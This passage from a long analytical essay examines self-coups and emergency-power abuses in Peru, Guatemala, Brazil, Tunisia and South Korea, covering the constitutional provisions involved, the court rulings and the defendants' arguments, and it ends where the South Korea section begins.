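The Inter-American Court of Human Rights made its best-known ruling on Peru's constitutional judges in January 2001, in a case about a later purge than that of 1992. In 1996 Fujimori's majority in Congress had passed a law that discounted his first term so that he could run again in 2000. Members of the constitutional court, which the new constitution had restored, held that the law could not apply to him, and in May 1997 Congress dismissed three of them. The Inter-American Court found that Congress had denied the judges the fair hearing and effective legal protection required by the American Convention, and it ordered Peru to pay their lost salaries.

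After the coup, the government dismissed hundreds of employees of the old Congress and barred them from challenging their dismissal through *amparo*, as it had done with the judges. In 2006 the Court held that Peru had denied 257 of them access to justice.

Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan in November 2000, after a video showed Montesinos bribing a member of Congress. Chile extradited him in 2007. In April 2009 Peru's Supreme Court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for the Barrios Altos massacre and for the killing of nine students and a professor from La Cantuta University in July 1992. The same judgment covered the kidnappings of Gorriti, whom soldiers seized during the coup, and the businessman Samuel Dyer, whom army intelligence held in July 1992. He received further sentences for an illegal search, for paying Montesinos $15 million in public money, and for wiretapping and bribery.

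On the coup's anniversary in 2017, Fujimori wrote from prison that it had been worth it. No court ever tried him for closing Congress, a charge that Chile's extradition order did not include. In 2007 Peru's Supreme Court convicted several of his former ministers for their part in the coup.

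## Guatemala 1993, Brazil 2022 and Peru 2022: three attempts that failed

Fujimori's success attracted imitators. President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala closed Congress and dismissed the highest courts in May 1993, thirteen months after Fujimori, and lost office within about a week. In December 2022 President Pedro Castillo announced that he was dissolving Peru's Congress, and Congress removed him about two hours later. That month President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil, who had just lost an election, discussed an emergency decree with his military commanders but never signed it.

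### Brazil: the draft

Bolsonaro lost the run-off of 30 October 2022 to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points. His supporters camped outside army barracks and demanded that soldiers keep Lula from taking office. He took office on 1 January 2023, and a week later a crowd from one of the camps stormed the presidential palace, Congress and the Supreme Court in Brasília.

Two days after the riot, police searched the home of Anderson Torres, Bolsonaro's former justice minister, and found a draft decree, according to Rappler. It was in a cupboard, the Brazilian news site Congresso em Foco reported. Torres denied writing it and said he had meant to have it shredded.

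The draft has a space for the date and Bolsonaro's name at the bottom. It would have declared a "state of defence" at the headquarters of the Superior Electoral Court, which runs national elections. A state of defence is the milder of the two kinds of emergency in Brazil's 1988 constitution. The stated purpose was to preserve or restore the "fairness and correctness" of the 2022 presidential election. A Commission of Electoral Regularity would have taken over the court's records and investigated its judges. The defence ministry would have chosen eight of the commission's 17 members.

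The draft borrowed heavily from Article 136 of the constitution, which governs the state of defence, but left out or reversed the parts that would have restrained the president.

| | Article 136 | The draft decree |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Grave and imminent institutional instability, or a major natural disaster, threatens public order or social peace | Alleged abuse of power and illegal acts by the electoral court's judges |
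| Whom to consult | The Council of the Republic and the National Defence Council | No reference to either |
| Area | Restricted, specified places | The court's "headquarters", defined to include every place that handled election records or vote data, with an option to add the regional courts |
| Time limit | 30 days, renewable once | The same |
| Who approves | Congress, which must receive the decree within 24 hours and can end it | No reference to approval; the leaders of both houses would get a final report |
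| Detainees | A judge must hear of each arrest at once; ten days' detention at most without a court's permission; no solitary confinement without outside contact | The same |
| Other court rulings | No power to suspend them | Any ruling that hindered or delayed the commission would have no effect until the 30 days were over |

The draft would have left the judges who could have protected the electoral court powerless for a month. In its time limit and rules on detention, though, it was more careful than the Reichstag Fire Decree, which gave detainees no access to a judge.

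The draft did not annul the election or specify what would happen if the commission found fault with it. The text mentions the official certification of Lula's victory on 12 December as a past event, so this version dates from less than three weeks before the inauguration on 1 January. Even without annulling the election, the decree could have given Bolsonaro an argument for postponing the handover, because a commission appointed that late could still have been at work on inauguration day.

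### The commanders who refused

A panel of five Supreme Court judges tried Bolsonaro and seven associates in 2025. Much of the evidence about the drafting of the decree came from Mauro Cid, Bolsonaro's former aide, who had made a plea agreement. Cid testified that Bolsonaro had read an earlier draft ordering the arrest of several senior figures and had cut the list to one, the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes. Cid had a motive to please the prosecution because he was testifying in return for a lighter sentence, but the majority found enough support for his account in other evidence. According to Strickland, Patriolino and colleagues (2025), in *Responsabilização é condição da pacificação*, Justice Cristiano Zanin did not find it credible that others had prepared the decree and a post-coup speech for Bolsonaro without his agreement.

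The more important evidence came from two of the three service commanders. On 7 December 2022 Bolsonaro met the army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, the navy commander, Almir Garnier, and the defence minister, Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, at the presidential residence, where an adviser read out the grounds for a decree. A week later Nogueira presented a version of the decree to all three commanders. The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, testified that he asked whether the decree meant the elected president would not take office, and refused to accept the document. Freire Gomes also refused. Baptista Junior said that Garnier had offered Bolsonaro the navy's troops, which Garnier denied.

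Both officers who refused had served Bolsonaro as commanders, and their testimony was awkward for them too, because it showed they had known about the plan for weeks without reporting it. That makes it more believable than Cid's. But Baptista Junior recalled Freire Gomes threatening to arrest the president, while Freire Gomes remembered only warning him about the legal consequences.

According to Congresso em Foco, Freire Gomes also told police that Torres had provided "legal support" for the attempt. Torres disputed this, and the court brought the two men face to face. They also disagreed about how closely the text from the meeting of 7 December resembled the one in Torres's cupboard. The case against Bolsonaro did not depend on the two texts being identical, because the commanders described the purpose of what they had heard.

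### Bolsonaro's defence and conviction

Bolsonaro's lawyers called the draft an "apocryphal document", but the electoral court unanimously rejected that argument when it admitted the text as evidence in a separate case, according to Congresso em Foco. Bolsonaro made a better argument in March 2025, when he said that a president who wants a state of defence must first convene the two councils named in the constitution. He said he had never done so, and that there had therefore not even been preparatory acts, as quoted by Itabira Online.

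He was right about the procedure, but his conclusion assumes that he meant to follow it. The draft did not mention the councils either. A president who sounded out the commanders first and planned to consult the councils later, or not at all, would have behaved exactly as the witnesses described.

On 11 September 2025 the panel convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. The offences were attempting to abolish the democratic rule of law, attempting a coup, criminal organisation and two counts of damage to property, according to La Prensa Latina's *Bolsonaro es condenado a 27 años y tres meses de cárcel* (2025). The majority accepted the prosecution's view that the conspiracy had begun in June 2021, when Bolsonaro started a campaign to discredit the electoral system. Castanet's *Brazil's former President Jair Bolsonaro begins 27-year prison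 sentence for coup attempt* reports that the conspiracy also included a plan to kill Lula, his running mate and Moraes.

Justice Luiz Fux, who voted to acquit him, argued that the case belonged in another court, that the defence had had too little time to review a huge volume of evidence, and that the law does not punish plans that nobody begins to carry out. The last point is the most serious, because nobody signed the decree and no soldier moved on the electoral court. But Brazilian law defines both main offences as attempts. The prosecutor-general's office (PGR) explained at the trial that this is because a successful coup overthrows the legal order that would punish it. A president also needs little more than a signature and the army's consent to carry out a self-coup, so it is hard to regard asking the commanders for that consent as merely thinking about one.

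The choice of judge is a fairer ground for complaint. Moraes supervised the investigation, led the trial and voted to convict, even though he was one of the plot's intended victims. Another judge could have led the case without weakening the evidence, since the commanders' testimony did not depend on Moraes.

The judgment became final on 25 November 2025. Moraes (2025) noted that Bolsonaro could not file a further type of appeal because only one judge had voted to acquit. Bolsonaro began his sentence at police headquarters in Brasília and is now serving it under house arrest. His lawyers have asked the Supreme Court twice, in May and September 2026, to annul the conviction. In the second request, they question how investigators stored and shared the digital evidence, according to Último Segundo's *PGR se opõe a novo pedido para anular condenação de Bolsonaro* (2026). The prosecutor-general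 opposes both requests, and by mid-November the court had not set a date for a decision.

A new law may shorten the sentence. Judges would no longer add together the sentences for attempting a coup and for attempting to abolish democratic rule when both crimes arise from the same events. Congress passed the law over Lula's veto in May 2026, and Moraes suspended it the day after its promulgation. The Supreme Court began voting on its validity on 4 December, and the vote was due to close on 15 December. Neves (2026), in *STF começa a julgar Lei da Dosimetria*, reports that the prosecutor-general defended the law even though his office had won the conviction, arguing that Congress may decide how severely to punish crimes.

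The reduction would not be automatic, and estimates of its size differ. Correio Braziliense's *STF começa a julgar Lei da Dosimetria* (2026) puts Bolsonaro's new term at just over 19 years, while Diario de Pernambuco's *STF deve validar Lei da Dosimetria, que pode reduzir pena de Bolsonaro* (2026) puts it at about 22 years at best. The second estimate may be higher because it includes an increase of a sixth to a half that the judge would add to the remaining sentence.

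### Peru: the announcement

Castillo, a rural schoolteacher and union leader, narrowly beat Fujimori's daughter Keiko in the 2021 presidential election. His opponents had a majority in Congress, which tried twice to remove him for "permanent moral incapacity", a vague ground in the constitution. Removal required 87 of the 130 votes, and it was far from clear that the opposition had enough for the third attempt, scheduled for the afternoon of 7 December 2022. Prosecutors were also investigating him for corruption.

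Shortly before noon that day, Castillo announced on television that he was setting up a "government of exception" to restore the rule of law and democracy. He said he would "temporarily dissolve" Congress, the same phrase Fujimori had used, and govern by decree law until voters elected a new one. The new Congress would have nine months to write a constitution. He also imposed a night-time curfew and declared a reorganisation of the courts, the prosecution service, the constitutional tribunal and the board that appoints judges.

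Article 134 of Peru's 1993 constitution allows the president to dissolve Congress only if it has brought down two cabinets, and Congress had not done so under Castillo. His government counted one refusal of confidence, but Congress said there had been none, because its leaders had rejected the request for a confidence vote without holding one. The dissolution decree must also call an election within four months, and Castillo gave no date. He left no role for the standing committee of Congress, which is supposed to examine the president's decrees after a dissolution. The constitution also gave him no power to reorganise the courts or to authorise the next Congress to replace the constitution.

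Almost everyone whose help Castillo needed refused it. The foreign, economy, justice and labour ministers were among those who resigned within the hour. The police commander, Raúl Alfaro, later testified that he did not comply when Castillo telephoned and ordered him to close off Congress, clear the building and arrest the attorney general. In a joint statement, the armed forces and the police then cited the two-cabinet rule and said they would not support any act against the constitutional order.

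Congress brought its session forward and removed Castillo by 101 votes to six, with ten abstentions. This was 14 more votes than it needed, and some of the members who voted for his removal had opposed it until that morning. His own police escort arrested him as he was being driven towards the Mexican embassy, where he hoped to find asylum. Vice-President Dina Boluarte took the oath as president that afternoon. Many Peruvians, especially in the southern highlands, saw this as Congress removing the president they had elected, and dozens of people died in the protests that followed.

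### Castillo's defence and sentence

Castillo's main defence is that he only read out a speech. He issued no decree, no soldier acted on his words and nobody took up arms, which Peru's penal code requires for the crime of rebellion. His lawyers also argue that Congress removed him without following its own procedure or hearing him. The main difficulty for the defence is Alfaro's testimony that Castillo ordered the parliament building cleared, which goes beyond a speech. The attempt had no practical effect because the police commander disobeyed.

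The trial court partly accepted the argument about weapons. Prosecutors had asked for 34 years in prison for rebellion, but on 27 November 2025 the court convicted Castillo of conspiracy to commit rebellion and sentenced him to 11 years, five months and 15 days. Betssy Chávez, his last prime minister, received the same sentence but has asylum in Mexico, according to Infobae's *Corte Suprema admite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra su condena* (2026). The former prime minister Aníbal Torres received a shorter sentence of six years and eight months because of his age.

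The change of charge may undo the conviction. In October 2026 Peru's Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeals, including Castillo's. Gestión's *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena* (2026) reports that his lawyers want him acquitted or the trial annulled. The judges also asked prosecutors to explain when and why the conspiracy charge was dropped from the investigation. La República's *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena al expresidente Castillo* (2026) cites unnamed court sources who expect the judges to annul the trial and order a new one, because a court cannot convict a defendant of an offence that prosecutors had already abandoned or were pursuing in another case. The judges had not yet held the hearing in mid-November, when Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026) appeared.

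Castillo has had less success elsewhere. In July 2026 the constitutional tribunal refused to annul his trial, saying that it does not decide criminal guilt (Vega, *Pedro Castillo*, 2026). He also cites a United Nations working group's opinion that his detention is arbitrary (Crónica Viva, *Pedro Castillo pide declarar ante la Corte Suprema*, 2026), but a Peruvian judge rejected a habeas corpus petition that relied on it. Even if the Supreme Court annuls the conviction, he will probably stay in prison for a time, because a separate pre-trial detention order in a corruption case runs until 8 March 2027.

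### Guatemala: after the decree

Serrano got much further than Castillo. He had won the presidency in 1991 without a majority in Congress, and by spring 1993 he had lost his allies there and faced large protests in the capital. On 25 May he issued a decree, "Temporary Rules of Government", which he presented as a way to rid the state of corruption.

Serrano's programme was almost identical to Fujimori's. His decree suspended important parts of the constitution, dissolved Congress and gave him its legislative powers. He also dismissed the judges of the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court, the attorney general and the ombudsman for human rights, and claimed the right to name new judges. He planned to call an assembly to amend the constitution, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *The collapse of Constitutional order in Guatemala* (1993).

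Serrano used force as well. Amnesty International's *Guatemala* (1993), a statement issued two days after the decree, cites reports that the authorities had tried to arrest the ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, and the presidents of Congress and the Supreme Court. The government also suspended some newspapers and broadcasters and routed news through the president's public relations office.

Although nobody had brought a case, the Constitutional Court declared the decree unconstitutional and without effect the same day. It relied on Article 268 of the constitution, which gives it the task of defending the constitutional order. According to Larios Hernández in *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy*, the judges held that the president could not dissolve Congress or remove judges on his own authority, and that judges could lose their posts during their terms only on grounds set by law.

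The Guatemalan judges were ruling on a decree that had dismissed them. If the decree was valid, they had no authority to strike it down, so the ruling could work only if other people still treated them as judges. It helped that they ruled quickly, before Serrano could replace them. Despite the censorship, Amnesty International had quoted the ruling by 27 May. Peru's constitutional tribunal had lost its members four days after Fujimori closed Congress, when troops already controlled the courts.

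Serrano ignored the ruling, and the government controlled the official newspaper that had to print it. The court therefore issued a second order, instructing the interior and defence ministers to help publish the ruling and the president to stop violating the constitution. This gave both ministers a legal reason to disobey Serrano, and it forced the defence minister, General José Domingo García Samayoa, to choose between the president and the court.

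The army had backed Serrano at first. Over the following week the United States, the European Community and other governments imposed or threatened economic sanctions. Business leaders, who feared for their exports, joined unions, students and opposition parties in demanding a return to the constitution. The electoral tribunal refused to organise a vote for Serrano's new assembly. According to Larios Hernández, García Samayoa announced on 31 May that Serrano had left office in accordance with the court's decision. Other chronologies date the announcement to 1 June. Serrano went to Panama, which gave him asylum.

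Larios Hernández, a legal adviser at the Constitutional Court, says the ruling played the main role, though she also credits public opposition, the army and business. The ruling seems not to have been enough by itself, since the army took nearly a week to act on it.

García Samayoa held power in practice, but Vice-President Gustavo Espina claimed the presidency. Members of Congress stayed away from the session to confirm him, and the Constitutional Court then declared him ineligible. On 5 June Congress elected de León Carpio, the ombudsman whom the authorities had tried to arrest eleven days earlier.

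### What decided each outcome

In Brazil, the army and air force commanders decided the outcome by refusing to support the decree. TRT World's *Lula says Brazil gave 'world a lesson in democracy' by jailing Bolsonaro* reports the prosecutors' view that the plot failed only because the top officers did not back it. Congress and the courts did not know about the decree, so they could not have stopped it at that stage, and they might have had little time to respond if Bolsonaro had signed it.

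Castillo failed because he announced the dissolution of Congress before securing anyone to enforce it. The police and the army left the chamber open, so its members could vote him out within two hours. Their vote also gave the police a lawful successor to obey. Persuading one or two more ministers to stay would probably have made no difference.

In Guatemala, Serrano lost the presidency because the army stopped supporting him, and economic and public pressure probably influenced the army more than the court did. The court's ruling mattered most for the succession. The judges had declared on the first day that Congress still existed, so the officers who abandoned Serrano had a lawful body to hand power to, and Congress could choose a civilian who had taken no part in the coup.

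## Tunisia 2021: the suspension of parliament under Article 80

On the evening of 25 July 2021, after an emergency meeting with military and security officials, President Kais Saied of Tunisia announced on television that he was dismissing the prime minister and suspending parliament. By the next morning, soldiers were keeping members out of the building. The army stayed with Saied, unlike the Guatemalan army, which abandoned Serrano within about a week. Saied had taught constitutional law, and he relied on Article 80 of the 2014 constitution, an emergency clause. He observed the article's ban on dissolving parliament for eight months.

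Tunisians adopted the 2014 constitution three years after overthrowing the dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. It divided executive power between an elected president and a head of government who needed the confidence of parliament. Kais Saied won the presidency in 2019 as an independent, and that autumn's legislative election produced a fragmented parliament in which the Islamist Ennahdha was the largest party. By early 2021, Saied was in deadlock with the prime minister, Hichem Mechichi, and Mechichi's ally Rached Ghannouchi, the speaker of parliament and leader of Ennahdha.

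### Article 80 and the measures of 25 July

According to Human Rights Watch's *Tunisia* (2021), Saied also lifted the immunity of members of parliament and took over supervision of public prosecution. The table compares his actions with the conditions of Article 80, using the English translation in Constitute Project's *Tunisia 2014* (2014).

| Condition in Article 80 | What Saied did |
|---|---|
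| An imminent danger threatens the nation's institutions, security or independence and hampers the normal functioning of the state | Cited the months-long political crisis and blamed the government for mishandling the pandemic |
| The president consults the head of government and the speaker | Said he had consulted both; Ghannouchi denied it |
| He informs the president of the Constitutional Court | Could not, because the court did not exist |
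| The measures secure a return to normal as soon as possible | Suspended parliament for 30 days, then indefinitely |
| Parliament is in continuous session | Suspended all its powers |
| The president may not dissolve parliament | Dissolved it in March 2022 |
| Nobody may present a motion of censure against the government | Dismissed the head of government himself |
| After 30 days, the speaker or 30 members may ask the Constitutional Court whether the circumstances are still exceptional | Faced no review, because the court did not exist |

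Suspending parliament was the clearest breach of Article 80, which requires parliament to remain in continuous session. Saied's defenders could reply that the article allows "any measures" the circumstances require and that a suspended parliament has not been dissolved. Arab Reform Initiative's *Constitutional or Unconstitutional* notes that he first announced a freeze of parliament's activities, which Decree 80 of 29 July reworded as a suspension of its powers. Under either wording, the requirement of continuous session lost its effect, because parliament can monitor how the president uses his extra powers only if its members can meet, question ministers and vote.

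Saied's dismissal of Mechichi also conflicts with Article 80. During the emergency, parliament may not bring down the government and the president may not dissolve parliament, so the drafters evidently wanted both institutions to stay in place. In normal times, Saied could have asked parliament for a vote of confidence in Mechichi under Article 99, but this would have been risky because a president who loses two such votes is considered to have resigned.

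It is harder to say whether the danger was imminent. Tunisia was in the worst weeks of its pandemic, and there were protests in several cities that day. But the deadlock, the corruption and the weak economy had lasted for months or years, and Article 80 was not written for long-standing problems.

### The court that was never formed

Article 80 resembles Article 16 of the French constitution but gives judges a stronger role. Tunisia's Constitutional Court was supposed to give a ruling, not just an opinion, within 15 days of an application. Members of parliament could have applied from 24 August 2021.

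The constitution had required Tunisia to set up a constitutional court within a year of the 2014 elections. Inkyfada's *Without a Constitutional Court, "We Have No Defence Against Authoritarianism"* (2021) describes how it failed to do so. Parliament passed the court's founding law in December 2015, after the deadline. Parliament, the council that oversaw judges, and the president were then to choose four judges each, in that order. Parliament's candidates needed a two-thirds majority, or 145 votes, and by 2021 only one had reached it.

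Mahdi Elleuch, a parliamentary observer whom Inkyfada interviewed, blamed Ennahdha and its ally Nidaa Tounes, which together had enough votes to elect all four judges. He thought they feared that the court would one day turn against them. His explanation is persuasive because in 2017 parliament easily elected three members of the electoral commission by the same two-thirds majority.

In March 2021 parliament lowered the threshold to three-fifths, or 131 votes. Saied sent the law back on 3 April, MENA Affairs reported. "I will not accept a court formed to settle accounts," he said in a speech quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Tunisian President Resists Parliament's Bid to Create Constitutional Court*. He also argued that forming the court would violate the constitution because the constitutional deadline had passed. By that reasoning, Tunisia could never form the court without amending the constitution.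 Elleuch pointed out that an amendment also required the Constitutional Court.

Parliament overrode the veto in early May. The Carter Center (2021), an American organisation that had followed Tunisia's transition, welcomed the override as promising. Article 81 of the constitution gives the president four days to sign a law that parliament has passed a second time, but Saied still did not sign this one.

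Saied's suspicion of parliament's motives was understandable. The Constitutional Court could remove a president for a grave violation of the constitution, and the speaker had revived the effort to set it up during a dispute with Saied. Removal required the votes of two-thirds of the judges, and the eight whom Saied would not appoint were just enough. But two-thirds of parliament, or 145 members, also had to vote for the charge, and the same parties had failed for years to gather that many votes for a judge.

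The new law might not have produced a court by July anyway, since 11 of the 12 seats were still empty. The parties were mainly responsible for the first five years of delay, and Saied for the last few months. An article on the Tunisian site Nawaat argued that, on a strictly legal reading, the departure from the constitution began in 2015, not on 25 July 2021. This is a fair criticism of the parties, but it does not excuse Saied, who could have left parliament open even though there was no court to review his actions.

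### The leaked memo

Two months before the suspension, the London-based news site Middle East Eye published what it said was a leaked plan for using Article 80 to take over the state. The article, *Top secret Tunisian presidential document outlines plan for 'constitutional dictatorship'*, describes a memo dated 13 May 2021 and addressed to Saied's chief of staff, Nadia Akacha.

The memo proposed that Saied call a meeting of the National Security Council at his palace, ostensibly about the pandemic, security and public finances. There he would surprise Mechichi and Ghannouchi by invoking Article 80. The two men would have to stay in the palace, without telephone or internet access, while he addressed the nation in their presence. Senior Ennahdha politicians and others would be put under house arrest. To make the takeover popular, the government would suspend taxes, utility bills and loan repayments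 for 30 days and cut the price of fuel and basic goods by a fifth.

The memo called the result a "constitutional dictatorship", meaning "concentrating all powers in the hand of the President of the Republic". Rossiter, by contrast, had used the phrase for emergency government within strict limits.

Nobody has publicly proved who wrote the memo. Middle East Eye said it came from Akacha's private office. A source close to Saied's advisers told the site that people around the president had been discussing the plan since April but had not given it to him directly. The presidency dismissed the memo as a fake. One of its officials, Walid Hajjem, said it "has no basis and never existed", according to an AFP report in The North Africa Journal, *Tunisia Islamists demand probe into 'coup plot paper'* (2021). Saied's supporters accused Ennahdha of forging the memo, while Ennahdha demanded an investigation.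 AFP reported that independent observers were also sceptical of the memo.

The events of 25 July made the memo look more credible, but they do not prove that it was genuine. Article 80 was the obvious starting point for any takeover by a Tunisian president, so a forger could have guessed it. Some details also turned out differently. Under the memo's plan, Mechichi would have stayed in office for a time, because removing him lawfully required a vote in parliament, whereas Saied dismissed him. Ghannouchi was to be held in the palace, but he went to parliament that night and protested at its locked gates. Whoever wrote the memo, its publication shows that Tunisians were already debating this use of Article 80 in May, well before the unrest of 25 July.

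### From thirty days to a new constitution

The day after the suspension, Saied met civil society groups and assured them that there was "no possibility that rights and freedoms will be trespassed", according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Within a month, Africanews (2021) reported that the interior ministry had imposed travel bans and house arrest on former officials, judges, businessmen and members of parliament. Human rights defenders said the ministry gave no justification.

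The suspension of parliament was due to end after 30 days, but the day before, Saied extended it "until further notice", a phrase that also appears in the Reichstag Fire Decree. Atalayar's *Tunisian president extends his full powers indefinitely* quotes him giving the reason that "Parliament is a danger to the country". Article 80 is meant for dangers to the nation's institutions, but Saied was now using it against one of them. He alone decided whether parliament was still dangerous, so he could make the emergency last as long as he liked.

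Decree 117 of 22 September 2021 went much further. It kept the preamble and first two chapters of the 2014 constitution, which cover general principles and rights, but the other provisions remained valid only where they did not conflict with the decree. Saied could now legislate by decree on political parties, unions, the courts and the security forces, and no court could review these decrees. He also abolished the provisional body that checked whether bills were constitutional (International Commission of Jurists, *Tunisia*, 2021). That body was Tunisia's closest equivalent to a constitutional court, though it could not have ruled on the emergency.

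The political science site Good Authority noted that the decree was supposed to be temporary but had no end date, and that Saied would choose the committee that would help him prepare reforms. Since those reforms included a new constitution, the emergency had become what Schmitt called a sovereign dictatorship.

On 30 March 2022 more than half of parliament's 217 members held an online session, and 116 of them voted to cancel the exceptional measures. Saied called this an attempted coup and dissolved parliament within hours, relying on Article 72, a general statement that the president ensures respect for the constitution. The authorities then began to investigate the members for conspiring against state security. But Article 80 forbade him to dissolve parliament and required it to be in session throughout the emergency, so the members had a better claim to be following the constitution than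 he did.

Saied held a referendum on his new constitution on 25 July 2022, exactly a year after he suspended parliament. Officially, 94.6 per cent voted in favour on a turnout of 30.5 per cent, so fewer than three in ten registered voters approved the text. Several large parties had called for a boycott, so it is impossible to tell how many of those who stayed at home opposed the text and how many were indifferent. The vote needed no minimum turnout to be valid. Saied brought the constitution into force on 17 August by the order reproduced in DCAF's *Décret Présidentiel n° 2022-691 du 17 août 2022* (2022). The new constitution kept the president's emergency power but no longer provided for the Constitutional Court to review its use after 30 days.

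### The case for Saied

Many Tunisians welcomed Saied's suspension of parliament on 25 July 2021. Earlier that day, protesters in Sfax, Kairouan and other cities had demanded that the government step down and parliament be dissolved, and crowds celebrated in the streets after Saied's speech. The pandemic had badly damaged the economy, and the budget deficit had exceeded 11 per cent in 2020. Saied's supporters believed that parliament could not solve these problems and that the parties had spent years arguing over posts.

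The deadlock between the president and parliament is the best argument for the suspension, because the constitution had left no working way to end it. On 26 January 2021 parliament approved 11 new ministers, but President Saied refused to swear them in, alleging that some had conflicts of interest. Prime Minister Mechichi and Speaker Ghannouchi thought the constitution obliged him to do so, and he disagreed. Under Article 101, the Constitutional Court should have settled such disputes within a week, but it had never been set up. The provisional body that reviewed bills in its absence said it had no jurisdiction, so the ministers could not take up their posts.

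But Saied was one side of this deadlock, which makes it a poor justification for giving him the other side's powers. He could have sworn in the ministers and pursued the alleged conflicts of interest in other ways, or signed the law that would have helped create the court. The pandemic is an even weaker argument. It was a good reason to want a more competent government, but Tunisia could have vaccinated people without suspending its constitution.

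The Tunisian General Labour Union (UGTT), the country's main union federation, took a middle position. In a statement of 24 September, reported by Tunisie Numérique (2021), it still supported the measures of 25 July as a historic chance to break with a decade of chaos and corruption, but refused to accept those failures as a pretext for Decree 117. Its distinction between a short intervention and permanent personal rule is reasonable in principle. By September, though, the union could do little except protest, because the measures it had supported had already suspended parliament, the institution best placed to stop Saied from going further.

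### The African Court's judgment

Ibrahim Belguith, a Tunisian lawyer who represented himself, challenged the decrees before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union court in Arusha, Tanzania. The court ruled unanimously in his favour in *Ibrahim Ben Mohamed Ben Ibrahim Belguith v. Republic of Tunisia* on 22 September 2022.

Tunisia objected that the case infringed its sovereignty and asked who had authorised Belguith to speak for the Tunisian people. The judges replied that Tunisia had accepted their jurisdiction voluntarily and that anyone could bring a case in the public interest. Tunisia also argued that Belguith should have gone to a Tunisian court first. The judges held that he had no remedy to try in Tunisia, because only the Constitutional Court could have heard his complaint and it did not exist. They also found that its absence violated his right to be heard.

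The judges accepted that restoring the normal functioning of the state could be a legitimate aim. They ruled against Tunisia because nothing on record showed that there was an imminent danger, that Saied had consulted Mechichi and Ghannouchi, or that he had tried anything milder before suspending an elected parliament. They concluded that the measures were neither lawful nor proportionate and violated citizens' right to take part in public affairs.

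This judgment has some limits as evidence. Tunisia contested the African Court's right to hear the case but did not answer the main allegations, so the judges had little evidence to weigh against Belguith's account. They also faulted Saied for not informing the president of the Constitutional Court, which did not exist. That seems too strict, because taken literally it would have prevented any Tunisian president from using Article 80, even during an invasion. The finding that he went too far is much better supported, because the decrees themselves show how much he suspended.

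The African Court ordered Tunisia to repeal the decrees, return to constitutional democracy and set up an independent Constitutional Court, all within two years. The new constitution had been in force for five weeks when the court ruled. Tunisia had still not formed a Constitutional Court when the two years ended, and in March 2025 it withdrew the declaration that allowed individuals like Belguith to bring cases against it directly in the African Court.

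### The conspiracy trials

Saied also increased his control over Tunisia's judges. In February 2022 he dissolved the council that protected their independence, and that June he dismissed 57 judges by decree. In February 2023 police began arresting prominent opponents on suspicion of plotting against the state. Saied called them terrorists and said that anyone who cleared them would be their accomplice.

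The largest case ended on 3 September 2026, when the Court of Cassation, Tunisia's highest ordinary court, upheld the convictions of 34 people for "conspiracy against state security" and terrorism offences, according to Human Rights Watch's *Tunisia* (2026). Their sentences were as long as 45 years. allAfrica's *Tunisia Court Upholds Long Sentences in Mass Trial of Opposition Figures* (2026) reports that four well-known politicians, Ghazi Chaouachi, Issam Chebbi, Jawhar Ben Mbarek and Ridha Belhaj, received 20 years each. Ahmed Nejib Chebbi, the 82-year-old leader of the opposition National Salvation Front, received 12 years, and Noureddine Bhiri of Ennahdha received ten. They can appeal no further in Tunisia.

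Bhiri was also on the leaked memo's list of people to put under house arrest. This is weak evidence that the memo was genuine, because any list of Saied's main opponents would probably have included him.

The charges included offences related to attempts to change the form of the state, according to Arab News' *Tunisia's top court upholds opposition convictions in a state security case*. Saied defended the prosecutions as necessary for national security and accused the detainees of trying to destabilise the country. He had also claimed to be defending the state when he acted against parliament and the government in July 2021, but now he was using that claim against individuals who faced decades in prison.

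The convictions of the 34 are poor evidence that they broke the law, though some of them may have, because the president had publicly declared the detainees guilty and had shown that he could dismiss judges. Amnesty International objects in *Tunisia* that the authorities made defendants attend hearings remotely, and defence lawyers said that they had only three days' notice of the final hearing.

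In October 2026 a court in Tunis also sentenced Mondher Ounissi, a former acting leader of Ennahdha, to nine years in prison and the journalist Zied El Heni to four. allAfrica's *Tunisie* reports that the court convicted both men of illegal contacts with agents of a foreign state and of failing to tell the authorities immediately about possible terrorist acts. The duty to report applies even to people bound by professional secrecy, so it could force journalists to choose between prison and exposing their sources.

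The courts have also pursued less prominent figures in the opposition to Saied. The Rio Times' *Tunisia Court Upholds 18-Year Prison Term* (2026) reports that an appeals court confirmed the sentence of Samir Abdelli, a lawyer and businessman who ran for president in 2014. The accusations included conspiracy against state security, disclosing state secrets and money laundering linked to terrorism. The court's reasons were not available when the ruling became public on 1 December 2026, so it was unclear which accusations the judges had accepted.

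## South Korea 2024: martial law for six hours

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament. Enough members got past the cordon to vote against martial law within three hours, unlike in Tunisia, where soldiers had kept members of parliament out of their building. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn.

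Yoon, a conservative former prosecutor, had won the presidency in 2022, but the liberal Democratic Party controlled the Assembly and kept its majority in the April 2024 election. During his presidency, the Assembly introduced 22 motions to impeach officials, and he repeatedly vetoed its bills. In late 2024, the opposition members of the budget committee passed a 2025 budget with cuts and no increases, which had never happened before. The constitution gave Yoon a single five-year term and no power to dissolve the Assembly.

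### The night of 3 December

Yoon began speaking on television shortly before 10.30 p.m. At 11 p.m. a decree in the name of General Park An-su, the army chief and martial law commander, took effect nationwide. The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, called all members to the chamber. The Korea Times (2025) reported that soldiers tried to enter the main building around midnight, and that some broke windows while members' aides and staff formed barricades and scuffled with them.

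At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to demand an end to martial law. According to Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Unanimously Passes Martial Law Lift Proposal*, Woo then declared the proclamation invalid and asked the soldiers and police to leave.

Yoon took another three and a half hours to announce that he would comply. He then said that too few ministers had arrived for a cabinet meeting "because it is too early in the morning", as quoted in Asia News Network's *South Korean President Yoon declares end to martial law after six-hour chaos*. The Martial Law Act requires the cabinet to deliberate before the president either declares or lifts martial law, and Yoon had moved much faster when declaring it.

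### The decree against Article 77

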